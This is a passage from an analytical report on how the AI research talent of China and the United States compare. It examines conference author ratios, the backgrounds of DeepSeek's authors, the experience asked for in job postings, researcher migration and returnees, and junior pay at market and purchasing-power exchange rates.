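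This ratio would stay high for years even if Chinese researchers stopped coming to the United States, because most of those already there tend to stay (Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 of them from 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions). Judging the current trend therefore requires a count of moves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, though more still arrive than leave (Fortune, 2026).

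The study also reports a ratio of 46 to 1 in 2022, so the imbalance appears to have shrunk by a third, but the evidence for this is weak. About 400 of the 867 authors in the 2022 sample worked in the United States, and KrASIA reports that 38% of top researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities. That makes about 150 people, so a ratio of 46 to 1 implies only three American-origin researchers in China. One more would have made the ratio about 38 to 1, and one fewer about 76 to 1. The 2025 ratio is more reliable because it is based on roughly 1,500 people in one direction and 50 in the other.

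Those 50 are not necessarily Americans, because a researcher's origin is defined as the country of their first degree. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree in the United States and then went home to work counts as an American-origin researcher in China. Fei-Fei Li, who grew up in Sichuan and took her first degree at Princeton, would also count as American-origin. First degrees are easier to look up than nationality or where someone grew up, but they miss people who emigrated before university. MacroPolo's editions also included Hong Kong in China.

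Retention rates have a similar weakness. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon before returning to China. The data don't distinguish Yang from someone who never left. China's 69% therefore includes people who learned much of their trade in the United States, which matters when asking where Chinese labs got their skills.

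Many authors also have not yet settled anywhere. According to Digital Science, a company that analyses research data, nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West. China AI Atlas, a website that follows Chinese-affiliated researchers at three leading conferences, lists 1,480 people in its 2025 cohort of PhD graduates and 164 in its 2015 cohort. Because the youngest cohorts are so much larger, today's figures depend heavily on people who have only just begun to choose where to work.

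### All researchers, elite authors and the people who run training

Estimates of the total number of AI researchers vary widely. Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. A separate report on research trends found 52,000 in China in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) lists 3,453 of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2,667 at Tsinghua, 992 at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba.

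In the Stanford index, however, the United States is far ahead. ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026) reports the index's figures as 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,500 in Germany. Since India ranks second, the index must either count fewer than 50,460 people in China or leave China out.

The American total in the Stanford index is almost 16 times Digital Science's, so the two cannot be measuring the same thing. Including inventors, who hold patents and may never have written a paper, would account for some of the difference. Neither set of numbers fits the conference data well. If about 8,800 NeurIPS authors worked in the United States, Digital Science's total would mean that more than 60% of American AI researchers had a paper at one conference in one year, which is hard to believe. The Stanford index ranks India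 above China, so it is probably missing a large part of Chinese research. These totals are useful for showing growth within a country but are a poor basis for comparing the two countries.

NeurIPS authors are a better-defined group, though "elite" is a generous word for them. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats them as roughly the top 20% of researchers because the conference accepts about a quarter of papers or fewer. But that rate applies to papers, not researchers, and a paper's authors may include a student who ran a few of the experiments. The conference also accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. MacroPolo still had good reasons to use NeurIPS, since most reviewers don't know whose work they are judging and citation counts, the main alternative, are easier to manipulate. Citation counts also tend to give China an even larger share.

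MacroPolo also examined a more select group, which it considered about the top 2%: authors whom the conference invited to give talks on their papers. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that 35% of this group were of American origin in 2019 and 10% of Chinese origin. By 2022 the shares were 28% and 26%. China was much weaker in this group than among all authors, 47% of whom it had trained, but it was catching up quickly. Since then, a researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team has led one of the top papers at NeurIPS, according to KrASIA.

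Far fewer people can lead a frontier training run, and they matter most for frontier models. Nobody has counted them, but if each of the dozen main labs has a few dozen, there are a few hundred in the world. They could be distributed across countries quite differently from the 25,000 conference authors.

There is some evidence that the teams training large models differ in makeup from conference authors. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. About 42% of NeurIPS authors in the United States have a Chinese first degree, an estimate that adds the 4-point rise in the new study to the 38% for 2022. OpenAI's share is far lower even though The Economist counted any degree and the NeurIPS studies count only the first. Labs vary, however. Half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, according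 to a leaked list mentioned by 凤凰网. Author lists on technical reports, such as DeepSeek's, are a closer guide to who trains large models than conference programmes.

### What a conference paper can show

Counts based on published papers probably understate the American AI workforce, because the big American labs are secretive. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose how much data they use or how long they train their models, according to AlgeriaTech's account of the Stanford index. Researchers who work on such things may publish nothing for years, in which case studies based on NeurIPS papers miss them.

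Counting researchers who don't publish could change the ranking considerably. China's lead of 6.4 percentage points is equivalent to about 1,640 of the 25,677 authors, so the two countries are level if American labs employ 1,640 more unpublished researchers of this standard than Chinese labs do. That is quite possible, since the big American labs have thousands of employees. But the difference would have to be several times greater to restore the American lead of 2022. Counting these researchers might put the United States first again, but it couldn't plausibly show that China is short of scientists.

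The ranking of leading institutions also reflects how much they publish. Peking University is now first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third, while Google was first in 2022. MacroPolo's method gives each paper one point, split equally among its authors' institutions. Google can fall in this ranking because it publishes less or because Chinese universities publish more, even if it is still just as able to train models. *Voices of Innovation*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the most-cited AI researchers were more likely to work in companies than the most-published, so a ranking by number of papers will tend to favour universities.

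NeurIPS is also only one conference, and MacroPolo describes its focus as theoretical advances in neural networks. Engineers who keep thousands of chips working together, or who write the software that moves data between them, may publish elsewhere or not at all. Using several conferences would capture more of these engineers, but would still miss those who don't publish.

A paper at NeurIPS is good evidence of scientific capability, and by this standard China is at least roughly level with the United States. Such a paper is much weaker evidence of practical know-how, because an academic group can test a new idea on a small model with a few chips, and most universities could not pay for anything larger.

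## Who staffs the labs, and how experienced they are

DeepSeek's technical reports list the people who worked on its models, so outsiders can look up their careers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the researchers credited on the lab's first five main papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, adds the reports on V3.2 and V4. More than half of the researchers whose careers they could trace have never worked outside China, and other sources show that most of the lab's staff are in their twenties. American labs usually ask for several years of work experience. This difference in experience could partly explain why Chinese models lag, but it may matter little, because hardly anyone had trained a large language model before 2020.

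### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston looked up each author in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications that records the institutions authors give on their papers. They found affiliations for 271 of the 356 people the update covers. Of those 271, 145 (53.5%) had never had an affiliation outside China, and 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Most of the 80 now work in China.

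The share rises to (145 + 85) / 356 ≈ 65% if all 85 authors without a known affiliation have spent their careers in China, and falls to 145 / 356 ≈ 41% if all of them have worked abroad. The 2025 study suggests that the higher figure is closer. The ten authors without affiliations in that study averaged 4.4 publications and 8.6 citations, so they were probably beginners who had not yet had time to hold a post abroad.

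OpenAlex also makes mistakes, because its software has to decide which papers belong to the same person and many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. In the 2025 study, the American affiliations of DeepSeek's authors included Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. The median author had 24 publications and the average was 61, which is a lot for such a young team. OpenAlex has probably credited some of them with the work of namesakes. This kind of mistake can give a foreign employer to someone who has never left China, and it also adds citations. The pair call the 80 authors with American ties the most accomplished group, with 4,108 citations on average, but mixed-up profiles would produce the same pattern. OpenAlex also misses some time abroad, since a student who took a foreign degree but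 published nothing there would seem never to have left China.

Citation counts are an even weaker guide to experience. The median author had 249 citations in February 2025 and 681 in the update little more than a year later, a much faster rise than experience could explain. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, and every citation of the R1 paper adds one to the count of each of its roughly 200 authors.

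The older figures are therefore better for judging what the team had achieved before its success. Zegart and Johnston used them to argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had suggested. They pointed to a "Key Team" of 31 people who appear on every paper. The 2025 study gives this group's median as 501 citations, although the update gives the earlier figure as about 700 and the new one as 1,200. The median for the 265 people OpenAI credited on its o1 model was 338. But this compares DeepSeek's most regular contributors with OpenAI's whole list. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249. Their average was 1,059, compared with 4,403 for OpenAI, whose average was raised by a few extremely well-known researchers. A researcher can also collect thousands of citations without ever running a large training job.

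The Key Team's work at DeepSeek is better evidence of that kind of experience. Anyone credited on all seven papers must also have been credited on the first five, so the team should be the same 31 people throughout. Between January 2024 and April 2026, they worked on everything from a first model with 67 billion parameters to V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion. Someone who joined at 24 could have gained all of that experience by 27.

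LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of a Chinese press report, names several people who have left DeepSeek, including Wang Bingxuan, whom Tencent hired, and Guo Daya, a main author of R1. Both belong to the Key Team. But TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek marked only 10 of nearly 300 research and engineering authors as having left by the time V4 came out.

### What job advertisements ask for

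The best comparison with American labs comes from job advertisements. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba, and compares the minimum years of work experience in 1,258 technical postings at ten Chinese and American firms. The American labs asked for 5.5 years on average and the Chinese labs for 1.6. Among postings that state a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years and the American average was still 5.5.

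The two Chinese averages differ because many postings counted as zero. If a share s of the Chinese postings state a figure, then

1.6 = 3.4 × s, so s ≈ 0.47

and the other 53% counted as requiring no experience at all. The study's notes give two different rules for this. One is that any posting without a stated requirement counts as zero. The other is that only campus recruitment does, and that the rest of the silent postings drop out. The second rule seems more likely to be the real one, because the first would have pulled down the American average too, unless nearly every American posting states a figure.

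But the second rule gives campus recruitment too much weight. Campus jobs make up over half of the Chinese postings in the comparison but less than 20% of the engineering jobs these labs advertise. If campus jobs count as zero years and have a weight of 20%, and all the others count as 3.4 years, the average is 0.8 × 3.4 ≈ 2.7 years. That is still only half of what American labs ask for, so the difference is real but smaller than in the headline figures.

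These numbers are the minimum experience required in job advertisements, and Wu and colleagues used the lower end of any range, so the people hired often have more. The numbers also leave out existing staff. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, point out that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. This matters especially for campus recruitment, where a single posting may cover a whole intake of graduates.

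The required years of experience can also come from almost any relevant work. Someone with five and a half years' experience in June 2026 started at the end of 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT, when only a few companies were training large language models. Most people who meet the American requirement must have spent part of that time on something else, such as search engines or cloud computing. That work is good preparation for keeping thousands of chips running, but probably less useful for choosing training data.

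Some of the difference extends beyond AI labs. The venture capital firm SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts entry-level hiring at 12 large American technology companies about 65% below its 2019 level. The Chinese government, by contrast, urges universities to treat campus recruitment as the main route into work. Wu and colleagues add that a programme only for students and recent graduates might break American employment law.

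### Hiring for promise and hiring for experience

According to LabIndex, DeepSeek almost never hired experienced professionals before 2025 and relied on new graduates and former interns. Of 172 researchers who had worked on three generations of its models, over 70% were under 30 and over 70% had no doctorate. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that DeepSeek looked for people born around 1998 with no more than five years of work experience. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the media that experienced people may be the right choice for short-term goals, but that basic ability, creativity and passion matter more in the long run (Exovera, 2025).

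Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that many core contributors at other Chinese labs are also students, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships. Kevin Xu of the newsletter Interconnected (2026) met doctoral students on one- or two-year internships with full access to data and chips. Their professors agree to this because universities have too little compute to test the students' ideas. White, in *Eight Days in China*, puts the researchers' average age at about 25.

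Lambert travelled with both of the others in April 2026, so their accounts are not independent. The three will have met many of the same people, and a lab may well introduce visitors to its most impressive young staff. But the labs' own recruitment material supports these accounts.

ByteDance Seed's *Top Seed Talent Program* is for new PhDs and student researchers. It asks applicants for good papers or open-source work, but promises to give their potential equal weight. Interns can choose their own topics and have the same access to resources as permanent staff. According to ByteDance, they spend the first two months settling in and exploring, the next four finding a worthwhile question with a mentor, and the rest of the year working on it.

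One intern led development of veRL, reinforcement learning software that White reports Alibaba's Qwen team now relies on. Another was joint first author on a paper about a technique that has saved ByteDance millions of hours of chip time. In a later advertisement, ByteDance Seed (2026) describes a graduate with less than a year's experience who worked on the pre-training design of its video model Seedance 2.0. Recruiters choose their best examples, but these show that ByteDance lets beginners work on its most expensive systems.

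ByteDance also planned to take on more than 7,000 student interns in 2026, over 4,800 of them in research and development, and to offer permanent jobs to more than half of the interns (GMT8 Press, *ByteDance launches its largest ever formal internship recruiting program*, 2026). Most of them will never train a frontier model, but the internships let ByteDance see how thousands of people work before deciding whom to keep.

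American labs hire people who have done the same job elsewhere more often than Chinese labs do. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) uses figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who had been one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models. Such a hire gives a lab someone who has seen how a rival makes decisions about its largest models.

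Chinese companies have also started hiring experienced researchers from one another. ByteDance reportedly hired Guo Daya from DeepSeek to help develop its large models (Wang, 2026, *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*). Now that China has researchers who have worked on several large models, its labs have less reason to rely on new graduates alone.

### Size, age and tenure

Chinese start-ups are small. White puts DeepSeek at around 300 people, most of them in their mid-twenties, while LabIndex gives about 200 from shortly before V4. MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, with an average age of 29 and nearly 74% of them (about 285) in research and development, according to iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. The ten companies in Zeki's data average about 2,100 technical staff each. At a small lab, the same few people have to deal with whatever goes wrong,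 whereas a large lab can let some of its engineers specialise in rare problems.

American labs are full of newcomers as well. Research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind, Nolan reports. If a lab's headcount grows by a fraction g in a year, then at least

1 − 1 / (1 + g)

of its staff arrived during that year. At these rates, that is 49% of the technical staff at OpenAI, 60% at Anthropic and 21% at Google DeepMind. The true shares are higher, because labs also have to replace people who leave. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had kept only 67% of the employees it hired over two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 78% at Google DeepMind.

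A typical engineer at Anthropic may have spent less time there than DeepSeek's Key Team has spent at DeepSeek. But many of Anthropic's recruits come from other frontier labs, while DeepSeek's have mostly come straight from university. The Chinese team would therefore look more experienced than Anthropic's by years in the job, but less experienced by years since graduation. It matters more here how many large training runs each person has worked on, which nobody has counted.

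### Too little experience, or fewer bad habits

A young team might do worse because its members are still learning. White found that most Chinese AI engineers had learned on the job how to write low-level chip software and build systems for reinforcement learning, because universities had not taught them. Beginners make mistakes, and mistakes in training waste computing time on chips, which does the most harm to a lab that is short of them. A team of graduates may also have nobody who remembers how an earlier lab dealt with the same fault.

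Chinese labs told Xu that language models are too new and change too fast for long experience in neighbouring fields to count for much. Lambert largely agrees. In a few years the main task has moved from building ever larger mixture-of-experts models to reinforcement learning and then to agents, and students can absorb each change without having to give up old assumptions. Lambert also thinks students are more willing to do dull work and less likely to fight to get their own ideas into the final model. These advantages are plausible, though labs that hire students are likely to speak well of them.

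Some evidence suggests that teams can learn quickly. Lambert wrote in November 2025 that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to come close to the best open models (quoted in Willison 2025). Some had begun work on large models only after DeepSeek. They could not have done this if training a good model took ten years of practice. But they could follow DeepSeek's published methods, which is easier than developing new ones. Lambert describes Chinese researchers as well suited to problems that someone else has already shown to be solvable. Inexperience might therefore do little harm to a lab that is catching up, but much more to one at the frontier, which has no published methods to follow.

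A direct test would compare teams with similar chips and methods but different numbers of past training runs. If experience matters, more practised teams should lose less of their compute to failed runs and restarts. If beginners learn fast, that difference should mostly disappear after a run or two. Labs presumably have the records needed for this test but don't publish them.

DeepSeek offers a small hint of how much experience helps. Its engineers reported, in a summary that Zegart and Johnston reprint, that they had no irrecoverable loss spikes while training V3 and never had to return to an earlier copy of the model. V4-Pro used about three times as much training compute, and its loss spiked repeatedly, although the lab had the same core team and more than a year of extra practice. Experience with the smaller model didn't prevent the spikes, but the team found a way to stop them. V4 also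 had a new design, so it's impossible to tell whether the larger scale or the new design caused the spikes.

Hiring could provide another test of whether practical experience matters. If a Chinese lab hired a few engineers who had kept very large training runs going elsewhere but were not known for new methods, and then got much better models out of the same chips, practical experience would be the likely reason. Moves like Yao Shunyu's to Tencent are a poor test because such hires bring ideas as well as experience.

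## Who moves between the two countries, and who stays

For most of this century, a Chinese student who wanted to do AI research at the highest level earned a first degree in China and a doctorate in the United States, then took an American job. A student can leave this path by staying in China for the doctorate, going home soon after finishing an American one, or leaving an American job in mid-career. Students who never left China have done far more to change the balance between the two countries than people who left American jobs in mid-career, though newspapers write mostly about the second group because its members are already well known.

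### Where the path changes

Until recently, most Chinese researchers who went abroad to study stayed there. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* reported that the number of Chinese AI researchers had grown tenfold in a decade but that most of them lived abroad. *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions, reports that more than 90% of Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates, the figure is about 83%.

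There is no such series for AI alone. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stay in the United States and 30% go back. This estimate covers only one person's circle, but it suggests that going home has become an ordinary choice.

The rate of return looks much higher among DeepSeek's authors, and the Hoover Institution study found that those who had spent longer in the United States were about as likely to go home as the rest. But the study cannot give a general rate of return because it covers only people who worked for DeepSeek, and a researcher who earned a doctorate in California and settled there would hardly ever appear on a Chinese lab's papers. It also cannot show that long stays have no effect, because it leaves out nearly everyone who decided to remain after a long stay.

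Staying in China for a doctorate is the newest of the three choices, at least for ambitious students. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told KrASIA that five or ten years ago there were "very few opportunities to work at the forefront of AI in China", and that by 2025 there were many. Universities have expanded to match, and MIT Technology Review put the number of AI degree programmes in China at about 2,000 in 2024. In China AI Atlas's records, the number of AI researchers taking a doctorate in China rises from a few dozen in each early cohort to hundreds a year in recent years.

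AI researchers tend to stay in the country where they went to graduate school, MIT Technology Review reported. A student who chooses Tsinghua over Stanford will therefore probably work in China for the next decade, but won't be counted among the people leaving the United States.

### One hundred researchers, six years later

The best evidence on mid-career departures comes from Sheehan and Zhuang. MacroPolo's sample of 2019 NeurIPS authors included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each of the 100 worked and found 87 still at American institutions, 10 in China and 3 in other countries.

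Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or holding postdoctoral posts. Many had moved from universities into industry since 2019. More than half of those in companies worked at Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Three had founded start-ups in the United States.

A sample of 100 leaves a fair amount of uncertainty. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

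1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.066

so the share of all such researchers who stayed probably lies between 80% and 94%. The same formula puts the share who went to China between 4% and 16%. Even the least favourable of these figures means that a large majority stayed through six difficult years. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Both countries had also restricted travel early in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in late 2025 there were still less than 30% as many daily flights between them as before it.

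The result is much weaker evidence about people who arrived later. All 100 had chosen the United States by 2019, so the sample excluded anyone who finished an American doctorate in 2017 and went straight home. Sheehan and Zhuang would have found the same 87 people even if no Chinese student had moved to the United States since 2019. Those 87 have had six years to find permanent jobs, buy houses and raise children. A student deciding today whether to apply to an American university has no such ties, and can find far better AI jobs in China than a student could in 2015.

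Comparing their result with the conference figures shows how much the newcomers matter. In 2019, 56% of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors were at American institutions. If nobody new had entered the field and 13% of that group had left, the share would have fallen to

0.56 × 0.87 ≈ 49%

In the 2025 sample, the share was only about 26%, or roughly 1,500 of 5,860 people. Departures at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found therefore explain at most 7 of the 30 percentage points. The rest must come mainly from people who have entered the field since 2019 and work in China, most of whom probably never left. The two samples differ in size and method, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

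The number can also grow while the share falls. If 38% of about 5,800 American-based authors had Chinese first degrees in 2022, and 42% of about 8,800 did in 2025, their number rose from roughly 2,200 to 3,700. Some of the increase will be students who had arrived years earlier and had only just begun to publish.

Many of these younger researchers may still go home. China AI Atlas finds that meaningful numbers of older researchers who studied abroad have returned, so a low return rate among 2023 graduates would be weak evidence that they plan to stay.

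### The returnees of 2026

News reports from 2026 give a very different impression, that prominent scientists are leaving for China. In July the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) listed recent arrivals, including a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reported that by September more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists had left American posts for senior jobs in China since January. The latest was Chen Ye, a specialist in semiconductor quality control with nearly two decades in the industry, who became a professor at Zhejiang University.

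These lists cover science in general, and most of the people on them have little to do with training language models. The Financial Times counted more than thirty researchers who went back to China from leading American AI labs. That count is more relevant because people who leave such labs know things about large training runs that scientists in other fields do not.

Times Higher Education writes of researchers leaving the United States "in their thousands". Its main figure is the Stanford centre's count of returning scientists, which rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The count covers chemistry, physics, the life sciences and a few general journals. Only a little over half of the nearly 10,000 scientists counted since 2004 returned from the United States. The count also ends two years before Donald Trump won a second term, so it can't show whether his policies have sped up departures.

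They may well have. Yisu Zhou, who studies public policy at Duke Kunshan University in China, told Times Higher Education that they had. Cuts and threatened cuts to research budgets have unsettled researchers in American laboratories, and a headhunter in eastern China told CNN that the changes could bring more applications to a government-backed programme for overseas experts. But these are informed opinions and expectations, and nobody has repeated the Sheehan and Zhuang exercise for people who were in the United States in 2024.

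A stream of prominent returnees is what one should expect even if nearly everyone stays. If 10% of a group goes to China over six years, the yearly rate r satisfies

(1 − r)⁶ = 0.90, so r ≈ 1.7%

An estimated 65 of the 3,700 Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors in the United States return to China each year, with a margin of error that runs from about 25 to 110. Because researchers who return make the news and those who stay do not, newspapers could report a new returnee every week even though more than 98% of the group stays each year.

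For the same reason, the lists are a poor test of whether returns are speeding up. If the rate had tripled in 2026, to about 190 people a year, reporters would still name only the most eminent, and a list of ten or thirty would look much the same. But a tripled rate would matter a great deal if it lasted, since about 27% of the group would be in China after six years.

Those who go back also tend to be unusually able, so losing 10% of the people can mean losing more than 10% of the talent. Of the ten returnees Sheehan and Zhuang found, two had founded start-ups, two held leading positions at big technology companies that focus on AI, and five were professors at top Chinese universities. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions found a similar tendency among Chinese natural scientists in the United States. Between 2003 and 2022, the more-cited half's likelihood of returning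 rose by about 3 percentage points relative to that of the less-cited half. Chemists account for nearly all of this change, so it may not hold in AI.

China's gain from returnees is harder to determine. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* argues that the American loss and the Chinese gain are less clear-cut than usually assumed. The Stanford centre's results agree with this. Chemists who returned outperformed similar colleagues who had stayed in the United States, whereas life scientists who returned fell behind theirs. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank, told Times Higher Education that returnees still face unpleasant bureaucratic and political constraints, and that some lose their foreign collaborators.

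### Yang Zhilin, Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu

Lee also said that a few departures might have an outsized effect, because researchers take "tacit knowledge" with them, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. Three well-known careers may show what difference that knowledge makes to a lab.

Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees in the Sheehan and Zhuang study, founded Moonshot in 2023. At Carnegie Mellon, Yang was lead author of widely cited papers written with some of the most influential people in the field. Some of that work aimed to help language models handle longer texts, and Moonshot's first product, the Kimi assistant, drew attention for the length of the documents it could read. Yang probably brought scientific ideas back to China, along with a reputation that must have helped the company raise more than a billion dollars.

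Yang is less likely to have brought much practical knowledge of training runs as large as Moonshot's are now. A doctoral student in the late 2010s could not have worked on a model like Kimi K2, because nobody had trained one. Moonshot's staff must have learned most of this in Beijing by training successive models.

Yang founded Moonshot, so it can't be compared with an earlier version of itself, but it can usefully be compared with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and built up the lab without an American degree, and the two companies' models were close rivals for most of 2025 and 2026. Evidently, founders did not need an American doctorate to start a leading Chinese lab. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further. It argues that people who never left the country are building China's frontier AI, though Moonshot is a counterexample, and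 it exaggerates when it describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China". Some of the American affiliations that Zegart and Johnston found among DeepSeek's authors may be database errors, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

Wu Yonghui's case is a better test of know-how gained at a frontier lab. Wu spent about 17 years at Google, where he helped build its neural translation system and rose to a senior research post at Google DeepMind. In early 2025 he joined ByteDance to lead basic research at Seed. Someone in his position at Google would know how the company chooses which experiments to scale up and what it does when a large training run goes wrong. Little of this appears in papers.

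But Seed was already a strong lab. It had been making language models since 2023, and its veRL software for reinforcement learning dates from 2024. Since Wu's arrival, it has produced Seedance 2.0 and more language models, but it has also taken on thousands of interns and reportedly hired Guo Daya from DeepSeek. Seed's earlier work, the interns or Guo could have improved its models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai made rapid progress over the same period without Wu, so only faster progress at Seed would be a sign of his influence. That comparison is difficult for outsiders because ByteDance keeps its flagship models closed.

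Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent is too recent to judge. As a doctoral student at Princeton, Yao led the work on ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. Many of today's agents work in a similar way. Tencent could have used ReAct without hiring anyone, because the paper is public. But it needed to hire Yao, or someone like him, to learn what OpenAI tried and did not publish, and to gain the judgement that comes from having seen the results.

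Tencent had been releasing its Hunyuan models for about two years before Yao became chief AI scientist in late 2025. The Chinese models that CAISI and AISI chose for their main tests in 2026 came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so Tencent does not seem to have overtaken those labs in Yao's first year. This is weak evidence about Yao's effect, since building a team and training a large model can easily take a year. Tencent also hired Wang Bingxuan from DeepSeek, so if its next models are much better, outsiders will have trouble telling how much it learned from Wang and how much from Yao, a former OpenAI researcher.

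The Stanford centre has studied larger numbers of scientists in the natural sciences. Its researchers followed scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors and then wrote their first paper with a returnee. A citation-based measure of their work rose by about 8% in that year and about 15% three years later. Among scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author, one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain of about 17%.

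These large effects suggest that returnees teach the people around them. The 17% finding is weaker because institutions that were improving anyway may have attracted more returnees, even though the estimate adjusts for how strong each one already was. The benefits were concentrated in chemistry and physics, with little or no effect in the life sciences. It is unclear whether an AI lab is more like a chemistry department or a biology department in this respect. If it is more like a chemistry department, judging Wu or Yao by their own output would miss most of what they contribute.

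### Recruiting foreigners

China launched the Thousand Talents Plan, its best-known programme for recruiting scientists from abroad, in 2008 and added a version for younger researchers in 2011. RIETI's *China in Transition* describes how local governments then raced to add their own schemes. Besides offering money, recruiters appeal to cultural identity, social status and the wish to take part in China's development. These appeals may well persuade someone who grew up in China and now works in the United States, but they give an engineer from India or Canada much less reason to move.

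China has since introduced the K visa for foreigners with skills in science and technology. A Shanghai immigration consultant told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday carried, that many skilled workers in India and Southeast Asia had shown interest. But WRTV's *China rolls out its version of the H-1B visa* lists serious obstacles, including internet censorship and the language barrier, and notes that the United States still offers many people a clearer route to residency. China had about 711,000 foreign workers in 2023, roughly one for every 2,000 inhabitants.

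China has so far had little success recruiting foreign AI researchers. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that the country was struggling to attract researchers from abroad, and conference data support this. In the Carnegie Endowment's sample, only about 3% of authors working in China earned their first degree outside the country. That is roughly 130 people, including some Chinese citizens who studied abroad and returned. The equivalent figure for the United States is about 2,300.

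China trains enough researchers to fill its universities and labs without foreigners, but it can't so easily replace foreigners' experience. By The Economist's count, only 15% of the contributors to GPT-5 have a degree from a Chinese university. If Chinese labs can recruit hardly anyone without such a degree, those are the only contributors they have a realistic chance of hiring.

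## What researchers are paid, and what pay shows

The pay gap between American and Chinese labs depends heavily on how yuan are converted to dollars. At the market exchange rate, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn more than twice as much as those at DeepSeek, but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for local prices. American labs have a clearer advantage in the shares they give their staff, although the biggest Chinese companies now offer a few people more than the average employee of an American lab receives.

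### Junior pay, converted twice

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn ¥50,000–100,000 a month, and they receive 14 monthly payments a year, so their annual pay runs from

14 × ¥50,000 = ¥700,000 to 14 × ¥100,000 = ¥1,400,000

On 3 December 2026 the official reference rate was 6.7052 yuan to the dollar, according to Xinhua's *Chinese yuan strengthens to 6.7052 against USD Thursday* (2026). But many things cost less in China, so 6.7 yuan there buys more than a dollar does in the United States. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which a basket of goods would cost the same in both countries. *China Highest PPP Conversion Factor*, a table of World Bank data, lists a PPP rate of 3.40 yuan to the dollar for 2025.

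| DeepSeek junior pay | Dollars at market rate | Dollars at PPP rate | $350,000 as a multiple, market | $350,000 as a multiple, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¥700,000 (bottom) | $104,000 | $206,000 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| ¥1,050,000 (middle) | $157,000 | $309,000 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| ¥1,400,000 (top) | $209,000 | $412,000 | 1.7 | 0.85 |

After adjusting for purchasing power, American juniors earn 13% more than DeepSeek's at the middle of the pay range, compared with 124% more before the adjustment, and DeepSeek's best-paid juniors earn more than their American counterparts. Epoch AI says American junior pay is around twice DeepSeek's "even after accounting for purchasing power", but this appears to be the unadjusted gap. In a footnote, it converts DeepSeek's range to $100,000–200,000, which implies 7 yuan to the dollar, close to the market rate.

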